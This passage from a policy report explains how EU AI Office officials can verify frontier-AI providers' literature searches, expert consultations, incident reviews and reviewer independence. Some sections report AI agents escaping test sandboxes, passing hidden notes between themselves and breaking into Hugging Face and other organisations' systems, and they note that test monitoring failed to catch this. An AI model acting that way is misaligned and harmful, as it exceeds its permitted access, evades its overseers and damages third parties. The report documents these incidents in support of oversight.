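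The provider in the example rated the risk as low because past attackers had lacked laboratory skills. The trial result that most challenges this reasoning comes from the beginners who had the internet but no AI. More than half of them learned to grow cells, a skill that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. However, over 90% of both groups failed the central sequence, even though they had a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. A careful provider could still rate the risk as low after reading the trial, but it would need to say which laboratory skills it thinks attackers lack.

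Participants had access to models from mid-2025, and to GPT-5 only from 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. A provider that releases a model in late 2026 therefore can't assume that it is no more helpful than those were. The models' safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, were off, so they didn't cause the trial to understate how much the models helped. But Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

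The provider can use the trial to decide what to test. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents in the assembly task, and this seems to have been one of the main limits on their usefulness. The provider can check whether its own model still makes such mistakes. If the file cites the trial and the test plan includes that check, the official has good evidence that somebody read the paper and used it. A thorough file might also mention the trial's funding, which AMSTAR 2 covers as well. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. This is hardly a reason to dismiss the result.

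Because the trial is the largest of its kind, it would be hard to explain leaving it out of a review of AI and biological weapons dated after February 2026. Including it is only weak evidence of a thorough search, since a chatbot would probably suggest it too. A better test would use ten or twenty papers, some of them obscure. The reviewer would have to keep the set private, or providers would add those papers to their lists.

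A high score can overstate how thorough a search was. In *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, a team listed 30 papers that its search ought to find. Its terms found 25 of them in one database and 29 across three, which the team reported as 96.7% comprehensiveness. But it had adjusted the terms until they found papers on the list, so the search probably found a smaller share of the papers that weren't on it. A search can also be more thorough than its score suggests. If a paper is missing from the review but appears among the exclusions with a sensible reason, the search found it and the reviewer merely disagrees about its relevance.

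### Repeating part of the search

A reviewer can also estimate how many relevant papers the provider missed, including ones nobody has thought of. The method comes from counting wildlife. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If half of the next catch is marked, she probably marked about half the fish in the lake.

For a literature search, the provider's list takes the place of the marked fish. The reviewer starts from the same question, inclusion rules and cut-off date, but doesn't look at the provider's list. She searches for relevant papers and then counts how many of hers the provider also found. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, give the formula:

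estimated total = (papers in the first list × papers in the second list) ÷ papers in both

In an invented example, the provider lists 120 relevant papers, the reviewer finds 60, and 45 are on both lists. The estimated total is 120 × 60 ÷ 45 = 160, so the provider found about 75% of the literature. The two lists together contain 135 different papers, which leaves about 25 that neither found.

With so few papers, the estimate is rough. Spoor and colleagues also give a version of the formula for small samples, with a margin of error. For these numbers, it gives a total of about 159 papers, with a range of 142 to 177, so the provider would have found between 68% and 85% of them.

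The formula assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to find a paper whether or not the provider found it. In practice, both sides will find the famous papers and miss many of the obscure ones. Suppose that 40 of the 45 shared papers are famous ones that any search would turn up. Among the rest, the provider found 80 and the reviewer found 20, with only 5 in common. That suggests 80 × 20 ÷ 5 = 320 obscure papers and 360 in total. With the same counts of 120, 60 and 45, the provider would then have found a third of the literature rather than three-quarters.

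The formula makes the same error in the Spanish plume experiment, where the true total is known. The two best tools found 42 and 40 articles, and all five together found only 57, so the two best must have had at least 25 in common. The formula would therefore put the total at 67 or fewer, but there were 102. Both tools ran into the same paywalls. A provider and a reviewer who both used AI tools on the open web would probably make the same mistake. Their searches might also both favour prominent authors, since Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that even the genuine references in papers with invented ones lean towards such authors.

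The reviewer can reduce the error by searching in a different way from the provider, for instance by following the references in recent papers instead of using a database. But if she searches only where the provider didn't look, such as in French journals, the overlap will shrink and the provider's search will look less thorough than it was. The same happens if she defines relevance more broadly than the provider did.

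The method's record in published studies is mixed. Spoor and colleagues used it in an easy case, comparing a database search of one medical journal with a search by hand. They estimated that the two searches together had missed 2 papers out of 160. In *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* (2013), Stelfox, Foster and colleagues applied it to a review on the quality of trauma care. After searching two databases, they estimated that 186 articles were worth reading in full, with a range from 180 to 194. Adding a third database raised the estimate to 236, far outside that range. The estimate for articles that met their criteria was much steadier, at 42 and then 43, and they had found 40 of them.

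Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009), in *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*, saw a similar pattern in a review on osteoporosis. They estimated that there were 1,838 possibly relevant articles, of which 1,246 had been found, and that 49 articles belonged in the final selection, of which 42 had been found. A reviewer will therefore probably get a better estimate if she counts only papers that clearly matter to the risk.

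When there are more than two lists, the estimated number of missing papers also depends on the statistical model. In one of the two reviews examined in *Boosting qualifies capture-recapture methods for estimating the comprehensiveness of literature searches* (2011), the estimate was 82 with one model and 127 with another. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports good results in simulations, but only with a sampling method designed for the purpose, which a provider's ordinary search wouldn't follow.

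Few researchers use the method, perhaps for these reasons. Cooper, Varley-Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review identifies six metrics and one method*, found it in only 2 of 50 studies of how well literature searches work. None of the 50 had set a threshold in advance for an effective search. Stelfox and colleagues suggest 80% as a possible point at which to stop searching, but researchers have not agreed on it, and the provider's range in the illustration, 68% to 85%, includes values above and below it. An official who fined a provider for finding 75% of the papers would have little to rely on in court.

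Even careful reviewers miss some relevant papers. For *Modular literature review*, a team checked its own work by running 29 extra searches. These returned 25 records, including four relevant papers that the team had probably missed. It had wrongly rejected one of the four, and the abstracts of two others left out details that would have shown their relevance. The team concluded that its coverage was adequate.

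The papers that only the reviewer found may be more useful to the official than the estimated percentage. The illustration has 15 such papers, few enough for a biologist to read in a few days. If none would have changed the risk rating, the search was good enough for its purpose, whatever the percentage. If one is the missed laboratory study from the earlier example, the official can ask the provider about that specific study.

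## Checking expert consultations and incident reviews

Suppose the provider in the example adds to its file, "Staff also consulted leading biosecurity experts and reviewed past incidents." The official can't repeat a consultation the way she can repeat a literature search, so she can check it only if somebody took notes. She can search the incident databases herself, but they contain only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

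### What a record of a consultation should contain

Measure 3.1 of the Code lists expert interviews and panels as a method but gives no detail. Under two other measures, a signatory's Framework must describe whether and how outsiders' input influences its decisions to go ahead with models. Its Model Report must then explain how it decided to go ahead with the model in question, including whether outsiders' input informed the decision. So the official can expect to learn at least whether such input was used. If it was, she can ask for the notes of the consultations.

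Useful notes would cover the following points.

| What the provider records | What the official can check with it |
|---|---|
| Whom it approached, why, and who declined | Whether the group covers the skills the risk involves, and who is missing |
| Fees, grants, shares and confidentiality terms | Whether an expert had something to lose by disagreeing |
| The questions, word for word | Whether they steered the answers |
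| The documents and model outputs the experts saw | Whether they knew enough to answer |
| Each expert's answer, in a form the expert has confirmed | Whether the provider's summary is fair |
| Disagreements and the reasons for them | Whether the summary hides a minority view |
| What the provider changed, or why it changed nothing | Whether the consultation affected the assessment |

The wording of the questions can affect whether an expert brings up evidence the provider missed. The provider rated the risk of a biological attack as low because past attackers had lacked laboratory skills. If staff asked a virologist, "Would you agree that laboratory skill is still the main obstacle?", she would probably say yes. If they asked what would have to change for an untrained person to succeed, she might mention the university study they had missed. The provider could call either conversation "an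 expert consultation".

A record like this would take staff perhaps an hour or two per expert. The harder problem is that some specialists speak more freely when nobody is taking notes, and people who work on weapons may not want their names in a company's file. The provider can keep the names on a separate list for officials to read at its offices, and let each expert correct the summary before filing it.

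Experts can also write down their own views. In its February 2026 Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers of its models, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to some non-public material and concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim, which is not the same as calling the risk high. METR published both the original and an updated version of its review, with an appendix explaining its process and the changes. Anyone can read the disagreement in METR's own words, whereas after an unrecorded phone call the official has only the provider's version.

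### Asking experts for numbers

Opinions from interviews are hard to compare. One biologist may call an attack "unlikely" and mean one chance in ten, while another uses the same word for one in ten thousand. Structured expert elicitation deals with this by asking several people for numbers under fixed rules. In a well-known version, the Delphi method, the experts don't know who gave which answer, so nobody defers to a famous name. The usual steps are:

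- Staff write a question precise enough to have one right answer.
- Each expert answers alone, giving a number, a range and reasons.
- Everyone sees the group's numbers and reasons, and may discuss them.
- Each expert answers again, alone.
- Staff combine the second set of answers by a rule they chose in advance.

In an invented example, the provider recruits seven biologists and asks them how many of 100 untrained people, using its new model and an equipped laboratory, could grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus within eight weeks. Their first answers are 2, 4, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60. After reading one another's reasons, they answer 4, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15 and 50. The median, or middle answer, falls from 10 to 8, and the average falls from 18 to about 14.

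Six of the seven biologists now agree fairly closely, but the last still expects half of the beginners to succeed. If the provider reports only the median of 8, its report is accurate but leaves out the most interesting answer. The seventh biologist may be wrong, but if he gave the missed study as his reason, staff could quickly look it up.

The official can use such a record to check things she could not check in a conversation, including whether the experts answered before they heard one another and whether they all moved towards the company scientist's answer. She can also ask when staff chose the rule for combining the answers. If a "low" rating ends at 10, the median of 8 counts as low but the average of 14 does not, so a provider that chose the rule after seeing the answers could choose its rating.

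Even well-informed people can make forecasts that are badly wrong. Far fewer beginners completed the central tasks in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial than the researchers had expected, with or without AI. A provider that keeps its experts' forecasts can compare them with later results, give more weight to the experts who did well, and use the record of past accuracy when it sets its safety margin.

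The Code doesn't require this method, and Measure 3.4 allows purely qualitative estimates of risk. But it also requires "at least state-of-the-art" ways of estimating, so an official could fairly ask why a provider whose rating rests on expert opinion collected the opinions over the phone. A panel takes weeks to organise, which is hard to justify for a remote risk. It also can't make up for a poor literature search. If none of the seven experts had heard of the missed study, their estimates could agree closely and all be too low.

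### Spotting a friendly panel

A provider can follow every step of a consultation correctly and still consult only seven people whose views it already knew. To check for this, the official can start with the provider's own literature review, because the researchers it cites are obvious candidates for the panel. If several of them have written that the laboratory barrier is falling, and none of them was on the panel, she can ask whether staff invited them.

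Unanimity can also be a warning sign if the field is divided. If specialists are split evenly on a question and the provider's staff chose six without regard to their views, all six would hold the reassuring view only about one time in 64. If nine in ten specialists hold that view, all six would agree about half the time, and the official could infer nothing from their agreement. She therefore needs a rough idea of how opinion in the field is split, which she can get by putting the provider's question to a few specialists the provider didn't consult.

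Comparing panels over time may reveal more. If the provider consulted eight people about its previous model and the two who objected are missing this time, the official should ask why. There may be a good reason, since specialists are busy, some refuse to sign confidentiality agreements, and some fields contain only a few dozen people. A list of who declined and when would settle most of these questions. The official should read answers from experts who have worked with the company before carefully but not discard them, because those experts may understand its models best.

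### Consulting the public

Consultations with lay people could contribute a lot on harmful manipulation but very little on biological weapons. The official would want to know how staff found the participants, how many refused, what they were asked and what the provider did with the answers. The most important question is who couldn't have taken part. A survey of a chatbot's current users about manipulation, for instance, leaves out everyone who stopped using it because it manipulated them.

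### Where providers must look for incidents

The Code calls for incident reviews in two places. Under Measure 3.1, staff study past incidents to learn how a type of harm comes about, regardless of whose system was involved. Measure 9.1 mainly covers finding serious incidents involving the provider's own model, so that the provider can report them. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the sources for finding them include police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also consider the methods they use to monitor models after release, such as user feedback and rewards for finding bugs. They must also tell users and businesses that build on the model how to report an incident directly.

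Staff who search police and media reports for their own model will come across other companies' models too. When a signatory lists its risks under Measure 2.1 of the Code, it must take into account relevant information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. It may also have to reassess its Framework after an incident or near miss at a competitor. The glossary defines a similar model as one that the signatory assumes, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances.

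Measure 3.1 lists incident databases as a source of model-independent information, although nearly all the incidents in them are tied to particular models. The external evidence is presumably the part that carries over to other models, such as how an attacker got past a safeguard. A useful entry would therefore name the incident and give its source, the date staff read it, what failed, whether the same thing could fail at the provider's own company, and what staff did next.

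### Incidents that nobody reported

If a provider searches three databases and finds two relevant incidents, either such incidents are rare or people seldom notice and report them. The official can't find out which by repeating the search or by using the fish-counting method, which compares two searches to estimate what both missed. That method can only estimate the number of reported incidents, because unreported ones can't appear in either search.

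Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise, the earliest in April. Anthropic hadn't known about them until it looked in late July, and neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed, so for about three months even a complete search of every database would have found nothing.

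While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic came across a set that the review's first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Incident databases record what gets publicity, and they can lag behind corrections. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-written summaries. Its entry of 1 September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers three organisations and dates the incidents between April and July, so the January case is missing. Another entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*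 (2026), is about the publication of a risk report, so a provider that counts entries would count announcements as well as incidents. The OECD warns that the monitor doesn't represent its official views. Staff should follow each entry back to the original report and check whether the company has since revised it.

A late discovery is also a reason to expect other incidents that haven't been found. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice misbehaving models when it found these incidents only after another company's disclosure. Anthropic reasoned similarly about a different lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as seeing an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the lapse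 had lasted eleven months. Anthropic retroactively raised its February risk rating from very low to low.

The provider in the example should reason this way about its two incidents. It can write that it searched named databases up to a stated date and found no reported case of an AI model helping with a biological attack, but it shouldn't write that there have been none. The AI Office may know more than any provider, because signatories send it their serious incident reports. It could pass on the lessons without naming the company, and signatories would then have to take them into account under Measure 2.1.

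### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had left off the filters that normally block such work. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet, though they could fetch software through an internal package server. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

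| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In training, an agent that can't reach the files it needs tries to get to the internet through the package server, and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving one another notes on the server |
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet through a flaw in the server, and an internal team notices some of this activity around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server. A security alert leads staff to the test, and the on-call team advises that it needn't stop |
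| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents find new ways to pass notes and to reach the internet |
| 10–13 July | Agents use leaked credentials and security flaws to get into Hugging Face, run code on 41 of its production workers and download four private code repositories |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, links it to Hugging Face and discloses it |

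The agents were trying to pass the test and had guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. An internal research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

The failed attempt of 8 May looks like a near miss in the Code's sense. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. Staff at another company could have searched every incident database in June and found none of these signs.

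Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements, and a careful provider would note this next to any facts it takes from that account.

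### What another provider's file should contain

By autumn 2026, every other provider of advanced models had good reason to record the Hugging Face incident in its files. A mention proves little, since everyone in the industry had heard about it. An entry such as "Staff are aware of the Hugging Face incident and consider it not applicable" is no better than the one-sentence literature review.

The official can learn more from the dates and sources. A file that cites only OpenAI's (2026) announcement of 21 July would show that staff reacted quickly, but they couldn't have learned the full chronology from it. The two months of warnings are probably the most useful part for another company, because they show what such a failure looks like while there is still time to stop it. If staff never went back to the incident after 26 August, they missed most of the evidence.

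The next question is whether the incident is relevant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model involved as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a leading developer would struggle to argue that its own best model is much less capable. The developer knows far less about the OpenAI model's tendencies, but the Code's definition allows it to use public information. It might have a better argument about affordances, for instance if its test agents share no server through which they could pass notes. That would be a good reason to doubt the incident's relevance, and an official could ask how staff had checked that the agents share no server.

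A provider may also reply that the agents were running without the safeguards in released products. OpenAI makes this point about its own products. Under the Code, models are compared version by version, so a released chatbot with its filters on may well not be "similar" to an unfiltered prototype. But a provider that tests its own models without filters has a similar version, and the comparison should include it because the same thing could happen again there.

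Measure 3.1 doesn't require the models to be similar, so a provider that concludes its model isn't similar can still learn from the incident under that measure. It would have to answer whether its sealed tests depend on a shared service that agents could misuse, whether it sets tasks that agents can't complete without leaving the test environment, and whether a security alert reaches someone who can stop a test. If the answers led the provider to change its tests, those changes give the official better evidence that staff read the report than a summary would.

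The last item is an update to the Model Report or a reason for not making one. Serious incidents involving similar models are among the grounds for an update, so a provider that accepts that the models are similar will find it hard to avoid one. If it decides they are not similar, it has to keep track of that as a key decision. A short dated note would do, and for a much less capable model a few lines might be enough.

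A company that released a new model in September had to complete a full risk assessment first, so the incident should be in that model's first report. For a model already on sale, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" after the provider becomes aware of the grounds. It seems sensible to wait for the technical report in late August to measure the incident properly, but a provider with no entry by the end of the year would have little excuse.

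### Anthropic's response

Anthropic has publicly done much of this. It began reviewing its own test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and looked specifically for cases in which Claude had got out of a supposedly sealed environment. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic found the incidents described earlier through this review, and it urged other companies to conduct similar reviews.

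Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) credits OpenAI's disclosure with prompting the investigation and showing that Anthropic needed to harden the test environment itself. Anthropic built a filter that blocks escape attempts as they happen and moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. It also asked outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable, which is directly relevant to what happened at OpenAI on 8 May.

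External evidence also changed what Anthropic tests. It built simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, linking outside evidence to model evaluations as Measure 3.2 requires. In another simulation, a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far such results apply to the real world.

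Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July, it described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Another provider that recorded the July explanation and closed the entry would now have the wrong lesson on file.

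The Hugging Face incident's effect on Anthropic's risk ratings is less clear. Anthropic's August Risk Report covers events up to 15 July, as thezvi notes, and OpenAI's disclosure came six days later. The report raised one misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but SiliconANGLE writes that Anthropic attributed this to incidents involving its own models. The report's coverage of those incidents was also incomplete. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of one that occurred during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. It is not public whether Anthropic has updated the Model Reports it owes the AI Office.

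Anthropic found incidents to report. A company that searched its transcripts and found none has much less reason to publish, so other providers may have searched even if they published nothing. The AI Office can ask them when they searched, how many test runs they covered and what they were searching for.

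## Who is qualified and independent enough to review

The official now has the provider's list of 120 papers on biological weapons, its search log and its consultation notes. To judge this material, she needs reviewers who know the biology, reviewers who know how to search the literature, and some assurance that none of these reviewers depends on the provider.

### Two skills in one reviewer

A virologist who saw at once that the invented university study was missing might not notice that staff had lost half the results by joining two search terms with "and" instead of "or". A medical librarian would spot that mistake in the log but couldn't say which of the lost papers mattered.

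Some people know both the subject and how to search its literature, such as biologists who have led systematic reviews, but there can't be many of them. Appendix 3.4 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, deals with the same problem in model evaluations by requiring teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. It suggests a relevant PhD, a published evaluation method or three years' work in the field as signs of competence, but it sets no such standard for people who search the literature or check those searches.

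Expertise can also make a reviewer less independent. A provider would consult the specialists who know most about laboratory skills, and may have paid them. Other specialists wrote some of the papers in question, and may be too quick to treat the omission of their own work as a serious gap.

| Possible reviewer | What it knows | What it may see | Whom it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's internal auditors | The company, and how to check records | Whatever the company opens to them, including staff | The provider, as their employer |
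| Outside auditors hired by the provider | How to check records, and biology if they hire a biologist | What their contract allows | The provider, for fees and repeat work |
| AI Office staff | AI, with a leaning towards cybersecurity | The Model Report and any records they request | The Commission |
| The Scientific Panel | Mostly AI, with some biosecurity | Replies to requests that the Commission makes for it | The Commission, which appoints it |
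| Experts whom the Commission hires | Whatever it hires them for | The model, and papers if the Commission shares them | The Commission, for fees |

### The provider's internal auditors

Internal auditors have the best access, since they can question the staff who searched.

Measure 8.1 of the Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the work is adequate. A company that wants the presumption of compliance gives ownership to executives who run activities such as research or product development. An executive who runs none of these activities, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring, which includes conducting the risk assessments. Someone like the head of internal audit, who reports to the board, provides assurance. Under this structure, the staff who searched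 for evidence wouldn't work for the person who wants to release the model, and someone else would check their work, but all of them would still work for the same company.

Small and medium-sized companies can have the board assess the work, for instance by approving the periodic assessment of the company's Framework, but a director who approves a Framework is unlikely to look at the search log.

Under Measure 8.2, boards must oversee whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge". That last item seems to include journal subscriptions, so an auditor could check whether the team had any. Measure 8.3 asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture, in which, for example, staff feel able to challenge decisions and suffer no retaliation for reporting concerns. Without such a culture, a biologist whose manager set a tight deadline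 is unlikely to write in the log that she stopped the review before she had finished.

An AI Office official can formally request the provider's internal audit report. She can probably believe any criticism of the search, but praise would add little to what she learned from the provider's own account.

### Auditors paid by the companies they check

Measure 8.1 also mentions outside auditors, "if available". They would be somewhat independent, but the company would choose them, pay them and decide whether to hire them again. Their report would go to the company's board. The Code requires the company to attach reports by external evaluators and security reviewers to the Model Report, but not the auditors' report.

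*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on how auditors' honesty is affected when the firms they audit choose and pay them. It covered 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The researchers randomly moved about half the plants to a different system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

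Those ordinary auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall compared with the usual differences between plants.

The experiment introduced random assignment, a central pool, bonuses and repeat measurements together, so it can't show which had the most effect. Repeat checks are the easiest part to copy for a literature search, because the papers stay in the databases. A central pool would need a new rule, since the Code leaves providers to choose and pay their own outside reviewers.

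Bonuses for accuracy would hardly work, because honest reviewers can disagree about whether a search was thorough, and a second team can't measure the true answer as it can with a chimney. Audits of AI companies get more attention than audits of factories in Gujarat, so a firm that approved a sham search at a famous company would risk its reputation. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic shows that outside reviewers of AI companies don't always give the answer the company wants. The gap between 7% and 59% is therefore a poor forecast for AI audits, but a good reason not to rely on an auditor whose work nobody repeats.

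### The AI Office's test for external evaluators

The AI Office has started to define independence for one group, the external evaluators that providers hire to test their models. Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires providers to use them unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the provider looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, proper information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. To count as independent, they must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider and be free to reach their own conclusions.

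On 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence to experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, the proposal drew positive feedback, questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring, particularly the criteria for financial and management independence. Financial independence is likely to be difficult to score, because an evaluator that gets half its income from one client is clearly dependent on it, but one that receives a single fee may not be.

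The AI Office picked participants for their experience in evaluating models or their work on AI governance. Some of them probably expect the AI Office to score them one day, so their approval is weaker evidence than outsiders' approval would be. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

The proposal doesn't cover external evidence, because Appendix 3.5 is about model evaluations. An organisation that has never done a systematic review could get full marks for testing whether a model gives dangerous laboratory advice. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) also excluded the Scientific Panel and the experts the Commission may appoint. Still, the criteria for independence and knowledge of the risk would easily apply to people who check literature searches. The AI Office would only have to replace skill in testing models with skill in reviewing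 evidence.

The AI Office could also borrow peer review from model testing. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that an EU network of evaluators peer-reviewed outside assessments of models in spring 2025. A few librarians and biologists could do the same for a sample of search reviews, which would be close to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

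### AI Office staff

AI Office staff don't live on fees from providers, but few of them are available. Counts of the safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models, differ slightly:

- Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 in late July.
- tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article relaying Politico, gave 37 at about the same time.
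- The *New York Times* gave about 40 in late September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.
- Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 had been new to the safety unit, it would have had more than 70 people by the autumn. The *Times* figure suggests otherwise, so AP may have counted the existing team as new.

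In July 2025, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter wanted 100 people in this unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. The unit has about two-fifths of the staff they wanted for it. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030, but for the wider task of supervising all general-purpose models, and judged the planned budget inadequate. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, puts the need at more than 150 and attributes slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales. The chairs had pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which approaches candidates directly, pays well above normal government rates and hires quickly.

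The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and spent much of his career on telecoms policy, according to tportal. He has no direct background in AI safety, though his scientific training may make him quicker than most to see why a literature search matters.

Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They are therefore better placed to judge what a provider has read about cyber-attacks than what it has read about pathogens. The unit has 40 people to cover four very different risks, so it can have only a handful of biologists, and perhaps none of them has time for this work.

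Officials are independent of the providers but subject to political pressure. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. An official could find that a provider's search was poor, and her superiors could decide not to pursue it. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology worries about the influence of headlines, and warns the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. If it did, problems that have caused no incident, such as a weak literature review on biological weapons, would have to wait.

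The AI Office has made some progress on the chairs' other complaint, that nobody there had the job of following the frontier of AI. At a November 2026 meeting of the Advisory Forum, which represents companies, academics and civil society, the AI Office presented a survey of recent developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If officials keep such a survey up to date, they'll have their own list of what a provider should have found.

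### The Scientific Panel and hired experts

The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026. Its 60 members serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity, and most work in academia. They send alerts, advise on which models carry systemic risks and how to evaluate them, and support market surveillance, according to the Commission's panel page.

The page lists the members' fields, which include risk assessment, cyber offence, misuse and the measurement of computing power. Biology isn't listed, although at least two members, Jassi Pannu and Cassidy Nelson, specialise in biosecurity. The panel could therefore spot a missing study on pathogens, but it would rely on the same two people each time. Nationality also affected selection, because the European Commission (2025) aimed in its call for candidates to include one to three nationals of each member state, provided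 that the panel still covered the relevant expertise.

The conflict-of-interest rules are fairly strict. Panel members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. They publish declarations of interest, keep what they learn confidential and take no instructions from anyone, and the AI Office has to manage any conflicts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A biologist who advises a provider for a fee therefore has to choose between that work and the panel. The ban on contracts seems to apply to the member personally, so it might not cover someone whose employer tests models for a provider. Outsiders would then have to look for that interest in the published declarations.

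Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the Code, are also members, as is Miles Brundage, who has proposed independent audits of AI companies. This work doesn't give them a financial stake in a provider's search, but a company could complain that they already hold firm views on how closely to check such searches.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped human control. By its second regular meeting, on 23 November, it had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to say, among other things, what they had changed in their risk assessments after the incidents. Contributing questions is much easier than issuing a formal alert, which needs a majority of the panel. A biologist on the panel could suggest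 a question about one published study, and the AI Office could include it in its next letter. At the November meeting, the panel also began to plan its work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must meet the same criteria as panel members, including expertise in AI, so a virologist with no background in AI might not qualify, and a librarian almost certainly wouldn't. It is also unclear whether the Commission could use this power to have someone repeat a literature search, because the power concerns evaluations of models. An ordinary service contract might be simpler, if it allowed the Commission to share the provider's confidential records.

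### How much staff time a check would take

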